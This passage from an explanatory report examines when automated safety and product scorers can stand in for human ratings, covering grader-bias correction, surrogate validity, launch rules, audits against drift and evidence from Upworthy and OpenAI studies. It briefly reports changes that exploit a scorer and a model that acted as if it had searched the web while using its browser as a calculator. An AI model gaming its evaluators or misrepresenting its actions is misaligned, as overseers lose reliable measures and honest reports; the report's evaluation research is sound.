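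The grader term measures how strict each person or scorer is. The model term measures how good each model's answers are. The last term shows whether a grader is unusually generous to one model, as a scorer might be to its own model family. This term matters most when comparing versions of a model, because a scorer that is more lenient on the new version can show an improvement where people find none. Researchers can add terms for particular questions or answer length. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term.

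The method can also separate consistent differences in strictness from random disagreement. In one of the institute's examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which would normally suggest unreliable graders. Alpha rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement came from some graders consistently giving lower grades. A developer could correct for that much more easily than for random errors. But all the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works, not how biased real scorers are.

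Dubois and colleagues suggest that researchers can treat a small enough grader effect as negligible, and mention a common cutoff of 0.18 on the log-odds scale. This cutoff may be too lenient for safety comparisons, because an effect of that size would raise a 10% harm rate to 11.7%. The regression also depends on choosing suitable terms, whereas prediction-powered inference needs only a random sample of ratings. Developers could use the regression to find which outputs the scorer misjudges, and prediction-powered inference to estimate the harm rate they report.

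## Product launches: when a change in score predicts a change in outcome

Calibration can correct a scorer's errors, but it needs new human ratings for every version of a model. A developer who wants to release some versions on the score alone has to show that past changes in the score predicted changes in the outcome. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, adapts the multi-trial method from medicine to this decision, using product launches in place of drug trials.

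The main example is a customer support agent at a software company. The team changes the agent's prompt or its underlying model, and a scorer judges whether sample replies resolve the customer's problem. The outcome is the share of real customers whose problem is solved without being handed to a person and who don't contact support again within seven days. Measuring that takes an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or new version. The team would like to skip the test when the score is informative enough.

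### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg separates four claims that people make when they call an evaluation valid.

| Level | Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Scorer and people label the same answers | Are individual verdicts right? |
| Cross-system | Scores and human preferences for different models | Does the score rank models correctly? |
| Unit | Score and outcome for the same user | Does a change affect the outcome only through the score? |
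| Trial | Effects on score and outcome in many past launches | Does a change in score predict a change in outcome? |

Most validations stop at the output or cross-system level, as the HarmBench classifier's did. The launch decision needs trial-level evidence.

Prentice's conditions correspond to the unit level, and Schultzberg proves that they neither guarantee trial-level surrogacy nor follow from it. Suppose every launch raises the score by 1 or 2 points and moves the outcome by exactly 1 point. In half of the launches, customers with higher-scoring replies do better and the outcome rises, while in the other half they do worse and it falls. Within each launch, the change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's conditions hold. But a launch that raises the score by 2 points is as likely to worsen the outcome as one that raises it by 1.

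For the reverse case, suppose each launch changes the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, while individual scores and outcomes also vary for unrelated reasons. A launch's effect on the score then perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome, but Prentice's central condition fails because, among customers with the same score, those on the better version still tend to do better.

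### How noise hides a relationship

Teams know past effects only approximately, which makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 across launches, the true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and the true R² is 0.6. The team measures each effect on the score with a standard error of 1 percentage point and each effect on the outcome with a standard error of 0.3 points. The noise therefore has variances of 1 and 0.09, and the R² that the team observes is:

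0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

The team can correct for this noise because it knows its standard errors. If the score and the outcome come from separate samples, noise inflates both variances but doesn't change the covariance. The squared covariance is 0.216 and the observed variances are 5 and 0.18, so the observed R² is 0.216/(5 × 0.18), or 0.24. Subtracting the noise variances of 1 and 0.09 gives a corrected R² of 0.216/(4 × 0.09), which is 0.6 again.

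In simulations with 200 launches, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53. The corrected estimate was still typically off by 0.17, so even 200 launches give only a rough figure.

The correction can also make a weak score look strong. When the errors in the two effects had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected R² averaged 0.86, although the true value was 0.6. This problem is especially likely in safety evaluations, because people usually rate the same answers that the scorer scores. A developer would have to estimate the shared error, as the joint model for cancer trials does, or have people rate a separate sample of answers.

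Past launches may also be a selected group, because many teams run an A/B test only if a change already looked good offline. In one of Schultzberg's examples, keeping only launches with above-average measured score effects cuts the variance of those effects from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting the usual noise variance of 0.5 leaves only about 0.05 to divide by, and the corrected R² comes out as 1 when the true value is 0.6. A team that knows how past launches were selected can correct for it with a different statistical model.

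### A scorer that treats two versions differently

Scoring more replies reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the scorer is more accurate on one version than on the other. In the support example a positive verdict means a good reply, so sensitivity is the share of good replies that the scorer passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. Let p be the true share of good replies, with 0 marking the old version and 1 the new one. Writing the earlier formula for the observed rate once for each version, then subtracting the old version's rate from the new one's, gives:

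measured effect = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × true effect + (Se₁ − Se₀) × p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) × (1 − p₁)

If the scorer is equally accurate on both versions, only the first term remains. If the effect shrinks by the same factor in every launch, the R² doesn't change.

Suppose the scorer's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95 on the old version, and the new version raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The new version's unfamiliar style lowers the scorer's sensitivity to 0.87. The first term is 0.85 × 2, or 1.70 points, and the second is −0.03 × 65, or −1.95 points. The team therefore measures a loss of 0.25 points, although the share of good replies rose by 2 points. If the team knew only that each error rate differed by at most 3 points between versions, it could conclude only that the true effect lay between −3.8 and +3.2 points.

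The same formula applies to a safety scorer if p is the share of harmful answers. When 1% of answers are harmful, losing three points of sensitivity lowers the measured harm rate by 0.03 points, while losing three points of specificity raises it by almost 3. When harm is rare, a developer comparing versions should therefore worry most about a change in the rate of false flags.

Some safety methods, such as those that alter a model's internal activations, could cause such a change directly. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) warns that strong alterations can make answers repetitive or incoherent. A scorer may still label that text unsafe, so a version that had only become incoherent could appear more harmful.

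### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg's rule uses the corrected relationship to sort each new change. The team ships the change without a test if the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is at most some limit, such as 10%. The team drops the change if the chance that it improves the outcome is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test on everything else. The rule assumes that effects follow a normal distribution and that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones.

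In the support example, past launches raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points on average. The fitted line is:

predicted outcome effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (score effect − 0.5)

True effects vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. The prediction must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points, for the chance of no improvement to be 10%. That requires a score effect of 2.94 points. The team therefore ships if the score effect is 2.94 points or more and kills the launch if it is −3.02 or less. The 2.94-point threshold is a surrogate threshold effect, like the hazard ratios needed in colon cancer trials, except that it also allows for noise in the new score.

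The thresholds depend heavily on how well past effects agree. The table keeps the 10% limit and assumes the team knows the true relationship.

| True R² | Ship at or above | Changes shipped | Changes killed | Shipped changes that don't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, 57% of changes need an A/B test. The error rates in the last column are below 10% because most shipped changes are well past the threshold. Teams that keep revising a change until its score just passes would lose much of that margin.

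Real teams also have to estimate the relationship from past launches. With a limit of 5% and an R² of 0.6, the error rate exceeded the limit for 20% of simulated teams with 100 launches and 6% of those with 400.

Combining different kinds of change is riskier. Suppose prompt edits lower both score and outcome by 3 points on average, and model swaps raise both by 3. Within each kind, the effects on score and outcome are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The R² is then zero within each kind but 0.81 when the launches are combined. A team using the combined figure would wrongly trust the score to choose between two prompt edits. Schultzberg therefore recommends defining the kinds of change before looking at the data. This doesn't help if the team doesn't know that some changes behave differently. In a simulation where one change in five came from an unrecognised group with a weaker relationship,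 the correction estimated the overall R² accurately, but 26% of shipped changes didn't help, when the method was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%.

### Why the rule hides later drift

Once a team adopts the rule, it stops measuring outcomes for the changes it ships without a test. In the support example, new A/B tests cover only changes with score effects between −3.02 and 2.94 points. If larger gains in the score stopped helping customers, the results of those tests could look much the same as before. Schultzberg proves that the test data are compatible with any error rate among shipped changes, from 0 to 100%.

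In one simulation, changes started to exploit the scorer, so once the true score gain passed 2 points, further gains made the outcome worse. The share of shipped changes that didn't help rose to 31%. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the changes the team would otherwise ship untested, by running an A/B test on each. The team can release each change to most users immediately and keep a small group on the old version, so the audit needn't delay the launch. In the support example, audited changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a persistent shortfall means the relationship has changed.

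With 40% of shipped changes audited, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs. Detection typically took three and a half periods of 150 proposed changes each, or roughly 27 audits. Unhelpful launches during the rest of the simulation fell from 59 to 23 per run. Auditing at this rate loses much of the saving from automated scoring, and a team that ships few changes would need a high rate to detect a problem in time.

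### Two analyses of Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the full procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on randomly assigned readers between 2013 and 2015. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, from 0 to 100, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After exclusions, 183 independent comparisons of two headlines remained.

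The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise had reduced the observed R² by only about a third, so it can't explain such a low figure. The threshold for shipping was 134 points, but the largest possible difference on the scale is 100, so the rule required an A/B test for every headline.

The rule worked as intended here, but the result is weak evidence about scorers in general. Clarity is an odd surrogate for clicks because a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. The results for each type of headline change were too imprecise to be useful because each type had only 9 to 27 comparisons.

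In an earlier analysis of the same archive, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) gave the scorer a task much closer to the outcome. They asked GPT-4o-mini to predict each headline's click rate, and averaged ten predictions to reduce randomness. They estimated the average effect of using a question from 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. They then calibrated the predictions against real click rates with a straight-line model and two more flexible methods, random forests and boosted trees.

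| Method | Effect of a question headline on click rate (points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Straight-line calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

Persson and colleagues also fitted the calibration on the earliest 80% of the tests and checked it on the rest. The straight-line model's average error was 3.8 standard errors from zero, while the flexible methods' average errors were within 1.6. They conclude that flexible calibration corrects the straight-line model's error.

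That conclusion is a little too favorable. The flexible estimates are statistically compatible with the real effect but fall about a third short of it. Boosted trees gave about −0.10 points with five predictions per headline instead of ten, so the estimate isn't very stable. Also, the held-out check tests whether predicted click rates are right on average, so a method could pass it and still get the difference between headlines wrong.

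The two analyses are compatible. Persson and colleagues estimated the average effect of one type of change, so they didn't need to predict which particular question headlines help. Schultzberg tested whether differences in a clarity score predict differences in clicks from one comparison to the next.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes Upworthy as a near-ideal case, because the changes are short, similar texts and language models are trained on a lot of writing about what makes headlines engaging. It argues that an A/B test on users identifies a change's effect by design, but a test on model predictions identifies it only if an assumption holds. As with a new class of drug, past data can't confirm that assumption for a new kind of change, where skipping the test would save the most.

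### Applying the rule to safety

Applying the rule to safety is an inference, because Schultzberg doesn't study harm. The outcome would be the human-rated harm rate, and the interventions would be safety training methods or other changes meant to reduce harm.

Auditing a safety scorer would be easier in some ways than auditing a product metric. People can rate stored answers from both versions of a model before any user sees them, so the audit needs no A/B test. A developer with only a few releases a year could audit all of them.

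The small number of releases is also the main obstacle. Schultzberg's example has 200 past launches, while major model releases happen a few times a year and each combines many changes. A developer could train 100 small variants that each differ in one safety method, but this would take 100,000 ratings if each variant and each comparison version needed 500. The results also might not apply to full releases.

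Each method's effect is hard to measure when harms are rare. Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful, and the true effects of different methods have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. If people rate 1,000 randomly chosen answers from each version, the standard error of an effect is 0.14 percentage points, so noise contributes eight times as much variance as the true effects. Even with 100 past methods, the estimated variance of the true effects would be smaller than its standard error.

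Developers can't assume that the next intervention will resemble past ones if it trains the model against the scorer. When Lee and colleagues trained models against Jev, missed harm fell with one form of reward and rose with another. A developer who treated that training as one kind of intervention would have combined opposite effects.

The scorer may change too. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, and its next version passed 29. The two versions agreed on more than 98% of the items in each test set. Lee and colleagues still recommend repeating the offline checks and the test under training after every update, and adding a new human audit if a different scorer replaces the old one. This suggests keeping every rated answer from past launches and rescoring it with the new version. Rescoring is cheap, since it cost them 14 cents for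 4,324 items.

The rule would also need a different definition of a mistake. It limits how often a shipped change fails to reduce harm, but counts a tiny increase in harm the same as a large one. A developer could instead limit the chance that harm rises by more than a stated amount. This limit would also suit releases meant to improve other abilities, which only have to avoid making the model more harmful.

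### Studies that measured both effects

The closest studies each cover only a few interventions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two safety training methods at OpenAI. Refusal training teaches a model when to refuse, while safe-completion training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. The paper compares the methods in two otherwise matched experimental models, and also compares o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training.

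Automated graders scored GPT-5 higher than o3 on safety, by 9 points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Between the matched models, safety scores rose on ambiguous requests and were similar elsewhere. Three to five people then judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. For the matched models, the figures were 90% and 87%.

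This is encouraging, especially because safe-completion training uses an automated safety reward, yet people who didn't know the underlying policy still saw the improvement. But two pairs of models can't provide a meaningful R², because a line through two points always fits perfectly. The graders and the people also used different prompts, so the effect sizes aren't comparable.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports measurements of one GPT-5 update in three areas. The automated figures below are calculated from the compliance rates before and after the update.

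| Area | Fall in undesired responses, automated tests | Estimated fall in real use | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

All three measures improved in every area, but clinicians saw the largest improvement where the automated tests showed the smallest. This may be because clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. Clinicians also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the automated tests focus on cases that earlier models handled badly. This focus may also exaggerate the improvement, because it lowers the old version's score.

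The best evidence on more launches comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used a language model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model. This gave 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates from three launches.

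When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual tests with challenging prompts also cover, the simulation was correct 92% of the time and the challenging prompts were correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Developers often use such prompts to make rare harms easier to measure, but this result suggests that effects on these prompts may be a poor guide to effects in ordinary use.

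Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. It did better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, but a developer can't tell before release which kinds those will be. Its largest error was for cases where the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

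The same graders produced both the predictions and the actual rates, so any consistent grading errors would appear in both. The study therefore tests whether simulated conversations represent real use, but not whether the graders' ratings match people's. If people also rated a random sample of simulated and real responses at each launch, the same design would start to provide the paired effects needed for trial-level validation.
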